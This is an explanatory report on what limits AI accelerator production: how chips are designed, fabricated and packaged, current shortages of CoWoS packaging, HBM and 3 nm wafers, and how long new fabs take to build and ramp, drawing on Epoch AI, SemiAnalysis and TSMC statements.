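# Bottlenecks in AI Chip Manufacturing: What Money and AI Labour Could and Could Not Speed Up

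## How an AI chip is made, and what it means for a step to be the bottleneck

AI chips are processors whose circuits suit the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are the largest designers, and data centres install their products, called AI accelerators, by the thousand. An accelerator is a package containing one or more pieces of processor silicon with stacks of fast memory beside them. One company designs the circuit, another prints it on silicon, and a third supplies the memory. An accelerator works only with all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many the world can make each month.

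### From design to tested accelerator

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, divides chip production into design, fabrication and packaging. Designers start from targets for performance and cost, write an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use design software to turn that model into a physical layout. Three firms hold 74% of the market for this software, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain. The vendor LeanSupplAI lists Synopsys and Cadence among the suppliers at this step. Some designers also rely on partners. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates chip component use, names Broadcom as Google's partner, and Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's.

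Each chip is designed for one process node, a generation of manufacturing technology such as 3 nm. The number once referred to the size of a transistor. It is now arbitrary, according to *Semiconductors 101*, a primer from Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, and only ranks newer technology against older. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. Google deployed the second, third and fourth versions of its AI chip, the TPU, at 15-month intervals, though the design work on successive versions may have overlapped. The design stage ends with tape-out, when the designer sends the finished layout to be manufactured.

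The next step is to make the photomasks, plates that work like stencils, each carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip. Some chipmakers produce their own, and specialists such as Photronics, Toppan and DNP make the rest. The semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that a 3 nm chip needs about 70 masks.

The masks go to a fab, a factory that makes chips inside a cleanroom. Fabs make many chips at once on each wafer, a thin silicon disc usually 300 mm across, so the industry counts capacity in wafers per month. Five firms supply 90% of the blank wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for advanced logic (processor dies on the 5 nm node and below).

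Inside the fab, machines repeat a cycle of steps. They deposit a film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, and shine ultraviolet light through a mask to print a pattern in the coating. Then they etch away the material that the coating leaves exposed, and clean the wafer. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, or polish the surface flat before the next layer. The first rounds build the transistors, and later ones build the metal wiring above them. About 20 of the 70 printing steps on a 3 nm wafer use EUV lithography, which prints with extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nm wavelength on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The rest use older DUV (deep ultraviolet) lithography, which needs several exposures to print very fine patterns.

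After the last layer is added, technicians test the wafer and saw it into dies, the rectangles of patterned silicon that go into packages. Yield, the share of dies that work, is typically between 50% and 85% at advanced nodes. Large dies have lower yields than small ones because a larger area is more likely to contain a defect.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from separate factories. Its makers stack memory chips and connect them with vertical wires through the silicon, so that data reaches the processor quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron share the entire market, with SK Hynix holding about 57%.

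Advanced packaging joins the dies and memory. The most used method for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS, which places them side by side on an interposer, a thin slice of silicon that carries dense wiring between them. TSMC does about 90% of this work. A failure at this step is expensive because the good dies and memory already attached are scrapped with the package. Packages that pass go through a final functional test and "burn-in", a period at extreme temperatures and voltages that exposes weak parts.

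Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies are made about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships, and that packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The memory has to be available by then. The 8-week figure recurs across Epoch AI's publications, but the logic figure varies. The *Methodology* assumes 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives 12. Part of the difference may come from the starting point, because the 10 weeks are counted from the finished wafer. They leave out the wafer's time in the fab, which can take months, as an engineer at a Samsung fab writes in *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. So even with every factory already running, a new order probably takes about half a year to become finished accelerators.

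### The scarcest input sets the output

Extra memory cannot stand in for a missing processor die, nor extra dies for missing memory. For inputs like these, output follows a minimum rule:

$$\text{output} = \min_i \frac{C_i}{a_i}$$

Here $C_i$ is the capacity for input $i$ and $a_i$ is the amount of it that one chip needs. The input with the lowest $C_i/a_i$ is the bottleneck, and only more of that input would raise output.

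Take some invented numbers. Dies suffice for 1.2 million packages a month, packaging for 1.0 million and memory for 0.9 million.

| Change | Dies suffice for | Packaging suffices for | Memory suffices for | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 1.0 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 50% more packaging | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 50% more memory | 1.2 million | 1.0 million | 1.35 million | 1.0 million |
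| 50% more of both | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 1.35 million | 1.2 million |
| 50% more of all three | 1.8 million | 1.5 million | 1.35 million | 1.35 million |

Increasing packaging by 50% adds no output. Increasing memory by 50% adds only 11%, because packaging becomes the limit at 1.0 million. If both increase by 50%, the dies run out at 1.2 million, so raising output by the full 50% requires expanding all three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a similar shift in 2025, when TSMC's expansion eased a shortage of packaging and memory became the tighter limit.

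The amount needed per chip matters as much as the capacity. Epoch AI calculates the logic wafers needed for a given number of accelerators by dividing that number by the product of three things: the accelerators' worth of dies that fit on a wafer, the die yield and the packaging yield. Suppose a wafer has room for 30 accelerators' worth of dies, 70% of dies work and 95% of packages work. Each wafer then gives about 20 accelerators, and 60,000 wafers a month give the 1.2 million in the example. A die yield of 80% would raise that to nearly 1.4 million without new machines, but this would not increase output while memory stayed at 0.9 million. A higher packaging yield, by contrast, would help whichever of dies, packaging and memory is short, because it reduces the amount of all three needed per working accelerator.

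Requirements per chip can also rise. Nvidia's H100 carried 80 GB of HBM and its later B300 carries 288 GB, so memory that was once enough for a hundred accelerators is now enough for about 28, though these are much more powerful. Because of such changes, analysts often count AI chips in gigawatts, where one gigawatt means the number of chips that fill a data centre drawing that much power. Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of memory.

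The rule is a simplification, because stocks can cover a shortfall for a few months, and a designer short of memory can release a version with less of it. But it holds well enough over a year or two, and it explains why an input's price is a poor guide to its importance. Akimitsu starts from a standard result in economics: when an input's price rises by 1%, the cost of the product rises by 1% times that input's share of the cost. If a chemical makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a tenfold price increase adds less than 1% to the chip's cost, and any chipmaker will pay it. But if the chemical is unavailable, output is zero. A large budget helps least with cheap inputs like this, unless someone can make more of them.

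### Why the answer depends on the time horizon

Some kinds of capacity take much longer to add than others. Lead time is the wait between ordering something and being able to use it. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build and a data centre less than one, and Amazon has built some data centres in eight months. CoWoS lines are simpler than fabs and can also be built sooner.

In the same invented example, a new packaging line might take one year to build, a new memory line two and a new logic fab three. A buyer orders 50% more capacity for all three today. After one year packaging capacity has grown, but output is still 0.9 million because memory supply has not. After two years the new memory line opens and output rises to 1.2 million, the most that the supply of dies allows. After three years the new fab opens and output reaches 1.35 million. Memory is therefore the bottleneck for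 the first two years and logic for the third. To get the fab by then, the buyer had to order it on the first day, when dies were the input with the most to spare.

This is why informed people name different bottlenecks without contradicting one another. Over a few months, whatever has run short limits production. Over several years, the supply of inputs with short lead times catches up, and the inputs that are slowest to expand limit production instead. Patel expects these to be ASML's EUV machines by 2028 or 2029.

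### Three ways to get more computing power

The AI computing power added each year equals the number of advanced wafers that fabs make, multiplied by the share that goes to AI and by the computing power that each AI wafer yields. Any of these three factors can grow while the others stay the same.

Making more wafers requires more fabs and machines, which have long lead times. Giving AI chips a larger share of existing wafer production is much quicker, since the fab already exists and AI firms only have to outbid the makers of phones and PCs. Epoch AI estimates that the four big AI chip designers used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, which in theory left room for a ninefold increase. But that capacity can be reallocated only once, and the amount left is shrinking. Patel argued in March 2026 that no more could be taken from phones and PCs. That seems too strong, since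 in the same interview Patel describes Apple moving from 3 nm to 2 nm while Nvidia takes most of the 3 nm supply.

Better chip designs, newer nodes and higher yield produce more computing from the same number of wafers. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expected chip efficiency to improve 1.35-fold a year and production of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold, for combined growth of a little over 2.2-fold. Dean expected fab capacity to grow by only about 15% a year, so most of the growth in production had to come from AI's rising share of the wafers, which cannot keep rising indefinitely. Dean therefore expected wafers to pull production growth down to about 1.25-fold a year, but only after 2027. Supply tightened sooner than that. In Patel's reconstruction of events, Google asked TSMC for more capacity and was told that 2026 could bring perhaps 5% to 10% extra.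 By May 2026 the Washington think tank CNAS, in *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), was calling chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing.

### Unlimited money and abundant AI labour

Two thought experiments help to separate limits caused by a shortage of money or brainpower from limits with other causes. Both are at least partly plausible. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a chip that costs $2 an hour to run does work worth $20 or even $200. Investors would then put trillions of dollars into chipmaking, and AI companies would use their AI workers to speed it up.

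In the first experiment, buyers with unlimited money can pay any price for anything on sale and finance any expansion that a supplier is able to carry out. They can outbid every other customer, order from all suppliers on the same day and guarantee purchases for years ahead. The guarantee matters because, as Patel observes, semiconductor firms have lived through booms and busts and hesitate to build for demand that may vanish. Money doesn't change which fabs, machines and trained people exist on the first day, or what engineers currently know how to do. Each physical task also still takes a minimum time. A new material or machine must pass qualification, the testing that a fab requires before using it in production. A new fab must go through its ramp, the period between its first wafers and full output at good yield.

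The second experiment, abundant AI labour, keeps the money and adds a practically unlimited supply of skilled thinking for design, analysis, planning and diagnosing faults. The Samsung engineer proposes defining it as AI that does all digital white-collar work at ten times human speed. This does not include robots, so AI labour alone cannot do physical work. The engineer lists several things it would leave unchanged, including the months that a wafer spends in the fab, the roughly one month that concrete needs to reach full strength, the assembly of lithography machines, and endurance tests that reveal a fault only after weeks of running.

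Thinking ten times faster can therefore speed up the work very little. Suppose that one round of improving a manufacturing process takes 16 weeks, with 12 for running test wafers and 4 for working out what the results mean (invented numbers again). At ten times the speed, the thinking takes under three days, but the round still lasts 12.4 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Even instant thinking would only cut the round to 12 weeks. Reducing the number of rounds would help far more. If better analysis also let engineers reach the same yield in half as many rounds, the work would go more than twice as fast. The engineer doubts that simulation can replace the test wafers, because a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350 that no current model predicts.

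## Packaging, memory and advanced wafers: where supply is short now

CoWoS packaging, HBM and advanced logic wafers have each limited AI chip production at some point since 2024. Suppliers do not publish how much of each goes to AI, but Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and over 90% of its HBM by value, but about 12% of its advanced logic wafers.

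### Supply and use in 2025

For each input, Epoch AI compared the amount the four designers used with world production. To calculate use, it estimated how many chips of each type the designers sold, mostly from their revenue and typical prices, and added what Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then converted the total into logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM, allowing for yield.

Epoch AI estimated the supply of each input differently. For logic, it worked backwards from TSMC's revenue. TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers, and since TSMC has about 90% of the market, the world total was about 445,000. For HBM, Epoch AI took the size of the market in dollars from Micron's published figures. TSMC does not disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI used analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumed steady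 growth in between.

Epoch AI also measured each supply over an earlier period to allow for the weeks between production and shipment. For logic, that period was the year from about September 2024 to August 2025, when fabs completed 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The corresponding totals were about 600,000 CoWoS wafers and $31.6 billion of HBM.

Wafer prices, yields, time lags and CoWoS capacity are uncertain, so Epoch AI ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It gave each quantity a lowest, highest and most likely value, then repeatedly picked random values within those limits and calculated the shares. Each published share is the median result. The simulation cannot correct for what the model leaves out, such as Google's and Amazon's own stocks, so these two companies probably used a little more than estimated.

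AI chip designers already had more than 90% of the packaging and memory supply, which left few other buyers to outbid, so making more AI chips would have required new packaging lines and new memory capacity. They still had other buyers to outbid for logic wafers. This is why Epoch AI concluded that packaging and memory were the main limits in 2025.

The CoWoS figure supports that conclusion better than the HBM figure. Epoch AI compared CoWoS use with capacity, so a high share means the lines were nearly full. It compared HBM use with sales, and because almost all HBM goes into AI chips, that share would be high even in a glut. The HBM share also rose partly because US export controls shut out Chinese buyers, who had been large customers in 2024. Epoch AI's May 2026 report that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out is better evidence of a shortage.

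By the end of 2025 the four designers' share of CoWoS had fallen to between 80% and 85%. Since then, packaging supply has tightened again, and logic wafers have become scarce because the main AI chips are moving to 3 nm at the same time.

### Advanced packaging

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. TSMC makes the interposers on a silicon wafer, attaches the dies and memory, and then mounts each finished piece on a substrate, the small board that connects it to the server. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, describes Nvidia's H100 as having an 814 mm² processor die with six places for memory around it. In the 80 GB version, five hold memory and the sixth can hold a blank piece of silicon for support.

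Packages have grown much larger since the H100. Engineers measure an interposer in multiples of the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 mm. TSMC already makes interposers 5.5 times that size and plans a version 14 times that size, with up to 20 memory stacks, for 2028, according to 周 in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. A 300 mm wafer has room for at most 15 of the current interposers or five of the planned ones, before counting waste at the round edge. With the larger interposers, TSMC could therefore double its output of CoWoS wafers and still produce fewer packages, though each would be much more powerful.

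Improving CoWoS yields would add at most about 2% to output, because yields were already above 98% in May 2026, according to the DIGITIMES reporter Monica Chen (Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*). Making more packages therefore requires more equipment and factory space.

In March 2026 packaging looked like the easiest of the three shortages. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) described TSMC's CoWoS packaging as tight but easing, and argued that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it could not make. Four months later TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (transcript of *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He also welcomed competition from Intel's packaging because it would help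 TSMC sell more wafers.

Demand for server CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside AI accelerators, probably explains part of the change. AI agents need more of these CPUs, and new models such as Nvidia's Vera and AMD's Venice also use advanced packaging. The bank Mizuho cited CPU demand when it raised its forecast of TSMC's 2026 CoWoS capacity from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month (TechNews, *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能*, 2026).

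#### How many CoWoS wafers a month?

Published figures for CoWoS capacity differ widely, and none comes from TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, citing industry estimates relayed by the market research firm TrendForce. TecnoAndroid gives 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, citing the Taiwanese press. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, attributes the figure of at least 200,000 in 2027 to "market chatter". Mizuho's 140,000 is the only one of these estimates that comes from a named analyst firm.

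Most of the disagreement disappears if some figures are averages for the year and others are for its last month. Capacity was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. If it grows steadily to 130,000 or 140,000 by the end of 2026, the average for the year is close to TrendForce's 106,000. The same reading works for 2027. DIGITIMES expects customers to need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers from TSMC that year, an average of about 180,000 a month, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

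| Period | CoWoS wafers a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI |
| Average for 2026 | 98,000–108,000 | Calculated; TrendForce reports over 106,000 |
| End of 2026 | 130,000–140,000 | Taiwanese press; Mizuho |
| Average for 2027 | 165,000–184,000 | Calculated; DIGITIMES expects demand of 180,000 |
| End of 2027 | 200,000–227,000 | Market talk; TrendForce |
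| End of 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese press |

This is a reconstruction, and the 106,000 could instead be an older estimate for the end of the year. Epoch AI collected estimates of 90,000 to 110,000 for that date before Mizuho raised its forecast. Either way, the sources agree that capacity roughly doubles in 2026 and grows by at least another 40% in 2027.

#### Equipment and testing

Packaging can grow this fast because a new line does not need a new chip fab, but the machines for it now take longer to arrive. TrendForce reported in October 2026 that lead times had risen from three to six months to as long as eight, while Chen said in July that they were at least seven to nine months. A machine ordered in December 2026 would arrive in about August 2027. TSMC reportedly stopped bargaining over this year's equipment orders and accepted existing prices so that its machines would arrive on time.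 In July its finance chief foresaw no bottlenecks to expansion. By October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, but said that TSMC had planned for this with its suppliers.

Testing may also limit supply, and wafer counts do not capture this. TrendForce's unnamed supply-chain sources said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times as long to test as the earlier Hopper generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. A test machine that handled 700 Hopper chips a day would then handle about 200 Blackwells or 100 Rubins, so shipping as many Rubins as Hoppers would require seven times as many testers. Each Rubin does far more computing, so testing time per unit of computing power rises much less. TSMC has not confirmed these figures, but larger packages with more parts would plausibly take longer to test.

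#### Alternatives to TSMC's lines

Other companies can take on some of TSMC's work. The packaging companies ASE and Amkor are doing part of the work for Vera and Venice, which leaves more of TSMC's capacity for accelerators. DIGITIMES expects demand for CoWoS-like packaging at the two firms to reach 466,000 wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level and about a fifth of the demand at TSMC. GlobalFoundries has agreed to make interposers for TSMC in the United States, with production increasing from the first half of 2028.

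Intel's alternative, EMIB-T, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate only where neighbouring dies need to connect, instead of placing one large silicon interposer under all the dies. Taiwanese analysts quoted by TecnoAndroid put EMIB-T capacity at the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would be 7% to 10% of TSMC's expected CoWoS capacity at the end of 2027, and about a sixth a year later.

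So EMIB-T can help in 2028 but will do little for 2027. DIGITIMES expects Google to adopt it for its TPU v9 in the first half of 2028, while Amazon plans to use a related Intel method for some Trainium 3 chips a year earlier. Intel said in July that it was meeting its targets for yield and reliability. In October an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T but could not get enough of it. Wei hinted that it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. That would return demand to the TSMC lines those customers had left.

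### High-bandwidth memory

HBM uses DRAM, the same kind of memory as phones and PCs, but delivers data much faster. The speed matters because a processor has to keep fetching the numbers that make up an AI model, and sits idle until they arrive. Memory can connect to the processor only along the edges of its die. By Patel's figures, a stack of HBM4, the newest generation, takes up 11 to 13 mm of edge and has 2,048 data lines, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DRAM along the same length of edge would deliver 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less.

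An AI company could get more memory from each wafer by using ordinary memory, but its chips would be slower. Patel doubts that this would be worthwhile, because much of the processor's capacity would go unused and customers with valuable work want their answers quickly.

HBM needs extra wafer area to achieve its speed. Chiam and colleagues estimate that it uses about three times as much wafer per bit as ordinary DRAM, and that the ratio is approaching four with HBM4. Part of each HBM die holds vertical connections and a wide interface instead of memory cells. Stacking causes further losses, since one bad layer can ruin the good ones. If each layer of a 12-layer stack had a 98% chance of working (an invented figure), 78% of stacks would work. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at about 11 billion bits a second per line, and memory makers find it hard to reach that speed at an acceptable yield.

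Demand for HBM is rising because there are more chips and each chip carries more memory. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have about four times as much HBM as its predecessor, Rubin. Epoch AI estimates that the four large designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip.

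Memory makers cannot expand quickly because they have nowhere to put new machines. They built no new fabs for several years after prices collapsed, and Patel does not expect meaningful new fab space until late 2027 or 2028. Until then, SK Hynix and Samsung are trying to fit more production into their existing sites, and Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan that made older kinds of chips. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027, even though some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

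The makers could also turn more of their existing DRAM wafers into HBM. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, but the shortage has raised ordinary DRAM prices so much that its profit margins now match or exceed those on HBM sold under earlier contracts. Chiam and colleagues conclude that AI companies will have to pay more for extra HBM, probably from 2027, when new contract prices take effect. Paying more would increase the HBM supply even without new fabs, but it would leave less memory for phones, PCs and servers.

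### 3 nm wafers

Until 2025, phones and PCs used most of TSMC's 3 nm output, and most AI accelerators used the 5 nm family of nodes. In 2026 Nvidia began moving from Blackwell, which uses the 5 nm family, to Rubin, which uses 3 nm. AMD had switched a little earlier. Google's TPU v7, Amazon's Trainium 3, Nvidia's Vera CPU and many of the network chips that connect accelerators to each other also use 3 nm.

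Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These percentages come from SemiAnalysis's own models of supply and demand, and TSMC publishes nothing that would confirm them. They aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 11% to 12%, which covers only accelerators from four designers, as a share of all 3 nm to 5 nm wafers. SemiAnalysis includes CPUs and network chips and looks at 3 nm alone. Both estimates can be right, and together they show that the low share in 2025 was a misleading guide to 2026. Spare wafers from the 5 nm family are of little use for a chip designed for 3 nm.

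According to Stratechery, Wei told investors in January 2026 that cloud companies had called TSMC's silicon their bottleneck, ahead of electricity. To get more from its existing fabs, TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm work and moving some process steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected its 3 nm lines to run above 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026. Beyond that, more output requires more cleanroom space.

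TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target. For 3 nm it has made an exception, with four additional fabs on the way. 张, in *台积电法说会*, reports the dates that TSMC gave in October 2026:

| 3 nm fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan (first addition) | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan (second addition) | First half of 2028 |
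| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

Only the first two can add to supply in 2027, and neither will run at full output for the whole year. For now, wafers from the Arizona fab also have to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, though TSMC plans to package chips in Arizona too.

*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all short by September 2026. HBM was short as well. Under the minimum rule only one input can limit the output of a given chip, but that input differs between customers. One may have memory under contract but no packaging, and another the reverse. TSMC also plans its packaging capacity to match its expected wafer output, which keeps the two close. Wei's remarks in July suggest that packaging was then the tighter of the two. Probably no single input is much scarcer than the others now, so expanding just one would raise total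 output only slightly.

### Taking capacity from phones and PCs

Chiam and colleagues expected smartphone chips to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026. They calculated that if a quarter of those, about 109,000, went to AI instead, TSMC could make roughly 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. Moving 5% would give about 100,000 more Rubins. At Patel's figure of 55,000 3 nm wafers per gigawatt, the larger shift would supply about two gigawatts of AI chips. This would be a useful but modest addition, since Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026.

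Those GPUs would also need packaging and memory. Rubin carries about as much HBM as the B300's 288 GB, so 700,000 of them would need about 1.6 billion gigabits, or roughly 5% of all HBM demand in 2026. Some of this supply could again come from consumer products. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in shipments of consumer devices would free 11 billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM. HBM uses three to four times as much wafer area per gigabit, so the same wafers would make about 3 to 4 billion gigabits of HBM, about twice what the extra GPUs need. But memory makers would have to be able to stack and test it all, and other AI chips and servers would compete for the same memory.

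Forecasts of how far consumer demand will fall vary a good deal, even within one firm. The SemiAnalysis article forecast a 10% to 15% drop in consumer shipments in its main case for 2026. In an interview the same month, Patel suggested that smartphone sales might fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026, a drop of 27%, and to 500 or 600 million in 2027. Patel expected sales of cheaper phones to fall most, because memory is a larger part of their cost. Those phones also contain less memory, so halving the number of phones would free less than half of the memory phones use.

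TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% between the second and third quarters of 2026, so its results do not yet show a collapse at the expensive end of the market. New phone models and higher prices may account for some of that rise. AI has been gaining share mostly because TSMC's output for it is growing faster than its output for other products.

AI chips can gain only so many wafers by taking a larger share of existing capacity. Raising their share of 3 nm wafers from just under 60% to 86% gives them about 1.45 times as many, even if TSMC builds nothing new. Going from 86% to 100% would add only 16% more and leave no 3 nm wafers for anyone else. AI designers may also be able to take a larger share at 2 nm, where phones are among the first large users, but that gain is limited in the same way. The industry also can't freely move capacity between logic and memory, because a logic fab needs a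 different mix of machines from a DRAM fab, and Patel says converting one into the other would take a long time.

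## Building and equipping a chip factory

Once AI chip designers have taken all the wafers they can from phones and PCs, they need new fabs. C.C. Wei told investors on TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* also gives a range of three to five years for a typical fab. Elon Musk is aiming for about two years from the first foundation work to volume production at Terafab, a chip complex that his companies SpaceX and Tesla are building in Texas.

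### Site, permits and utilities

A fab runs day and night and needs large, steady supplies of water and electricity. Chipmakers check these first when choosing a site, according to an industry official quoted in The Korea Times' *US, Japan emerge as Korean chipmakers' production bases amid AI boom* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks*, a two-fab project in Sherman, Texas, is expected to use 30 to 38 million litres of water a day at first and up to 95 million later, and TSMC's Phoenix campus will reportedly draw about 1.9 gigawatts of electricity when complete.

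The stage before construction can last a few months or several years. The memory maker Micron announced a large fab complex in Clay, New York, in October 2022 and planned to start construction in 2024, according to the contractor AMTS. It broke ground on 16 January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Micron breaks ground on $24bn Singapore wafer fab* (2026). Construction therefore began one to two years later than planned.

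SpaceX moved much faster in Grimes County, Texas. It applied to the county in May 2026 and announced the site in early August, and contractors were digging foundations by about the start of September. The land, near a reservoir, once held a coal-fired power station, as Park reports for the website Forkast. At a public hearing, residents objected to the water use and the planned gas generators, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). The county still waived all property tax in return for $10 million upfront and $20 million a year for 35 years.

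A company needs permits before it can lay foundations, but it can design the building and order machines while it waits. SpaceX reportedly ordered chipmaking equipment in April, four months before it announced the site.

Official start dates can make fab construction look longer than it is. A US federal tax credit covers 35% of qualifying spending on a fab if construction technically begins before the end of 2026, so companies have a reason to start a little work early.

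### Foundations, shell and cleanroom

Small vibrations can spoil the patterns that a lithography machine prints. Engineers have to allow for footsteps, pumps, and even nearby roads and railways, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Structural Engineering's Importance in Semiconductor Fab Design*. They stiffen the structure, put the machines on special bases and keep heavy utility equipment apart from the cleanroom. The soil at Samsung's site in Taylor, Texas, is caliche, a hard, uneven material that can support a motorway but does not hold a fab still enough, according to the newsletter author anastasiintech.

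Exyte, which has built about 300 fabs, estimates that a big advanced fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of labour, 83,000 tons of steel and 600,000 cubic metres of concrete, according to damnang2's *Terafab is bullshit*. Exyte also estimates that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States.

By a rough calculation, 6,000 people each working 170 hours a month would take about 34 months to complete 35 million hours of work, and twice as many people would take 17 months. These results are close to Exyte's two figures, so a larger workforce or more shifts could plausibly explain much of Taiwan's advantage. But doubling the workforce again would not halve the time again, because crews get in each other's way and concrete hardens no faster.

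In an Intel fab, three of the four levels exist to support the cleanroom. Crews install systems for gases, chemicals, very pure water, waste and power, and most of these have to work before the cleanroom can. In *A phase-by-phase guide to semiconductor readiness*, the facilities company ABM calls this installation work the densest and most interdependent part of the job. Workers also have to control dust from the first day, so they cannot simply do dirty and clean work side by side.

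Chipmakers can finish a building in parts. SK Hynix is opening its new memory fab in Yongin, South Korea, one cleanroom at a time. By November 2026 the building was 89% complete, and the company had moved the first opening forward by three months to February 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Inside SK hynix's $655 million chip test bed*. That is a modest gain, given that the company's products are sold out.

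### Delivering, installing and calibrating the tools

The chip industry calls the machines that process wafers "tools". Once a cleanroom opens, workers move the tools in, connect them to power and gas, fine-tune them and begin trial runs, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *P5, M17, Y2*. Exyte counts about 2,000 tools in a large fab, averaging 50 connections each, or 100,000 in total. In Arizona, TSMC relies on specialist contractors for this work, including the Taiwanese firms United Integrated Services and Marketech, according to the newsletter techsoda.

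The time needed varies a lot:

- TSMC had finished construction of its second Arizona fab by April 2026. It planned to start installing tools in October and run the first lines in the first half of 2027, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). With volume production due in the third quarter of 2027, that leaves 9 to 11 months after the first tools.
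- SemiAnalysis expects Terafab's first phase to take 17 months to equip. At that speed, crews fitting out a fab of Exyte's size would have to finish about 27 tools every week.
- Intel began installing tools at its Fab 62 in Arizona in October 2026 and expects to start operating there before the end of 2028, up to 26 months later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*.

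TSMC is installing a process it already runs in Taiwan, which probably explains much of its speed. Intel has not said which process Fab 62 will use.

Tool work can overlap with construction. The city of Taylor issues occupancy permits to Samsung one area at a time, and by February 2026 it had approved about 88,000 square feet (Lee, 2026, *Samsung secures key operation approval for $37B Taylor factory*). That was under 2% of the floor space Samsung had to complete by the end of the year, but it was enough to prepare for testing EUV machines. A fab can also make its first wafers before it has all its tools, but it needs at least one working tool of each type, because a single missing type would hold up every wafer.

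### First wafers and the ramp

Companies usually announce when volume production will start, and full output comes later. TSMC plans to start commercial production at a possible fab in Brazos County, Texas, in 2031 and reach full operation in 2032. The one to two years that Wei gives for ramp-up cover this period, when engineers look for the causes of defects and adjust the process. They learn slowly because each test wafer spends months in the fab.

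Samsung's 2 nm process, for example, has been difficult to ramp up. Samsung began mass production in 2025, but yields are still reportedly near 55%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* (2026). A delayed engineering run on this process also set back Tesla's AI6 chip by about six months.

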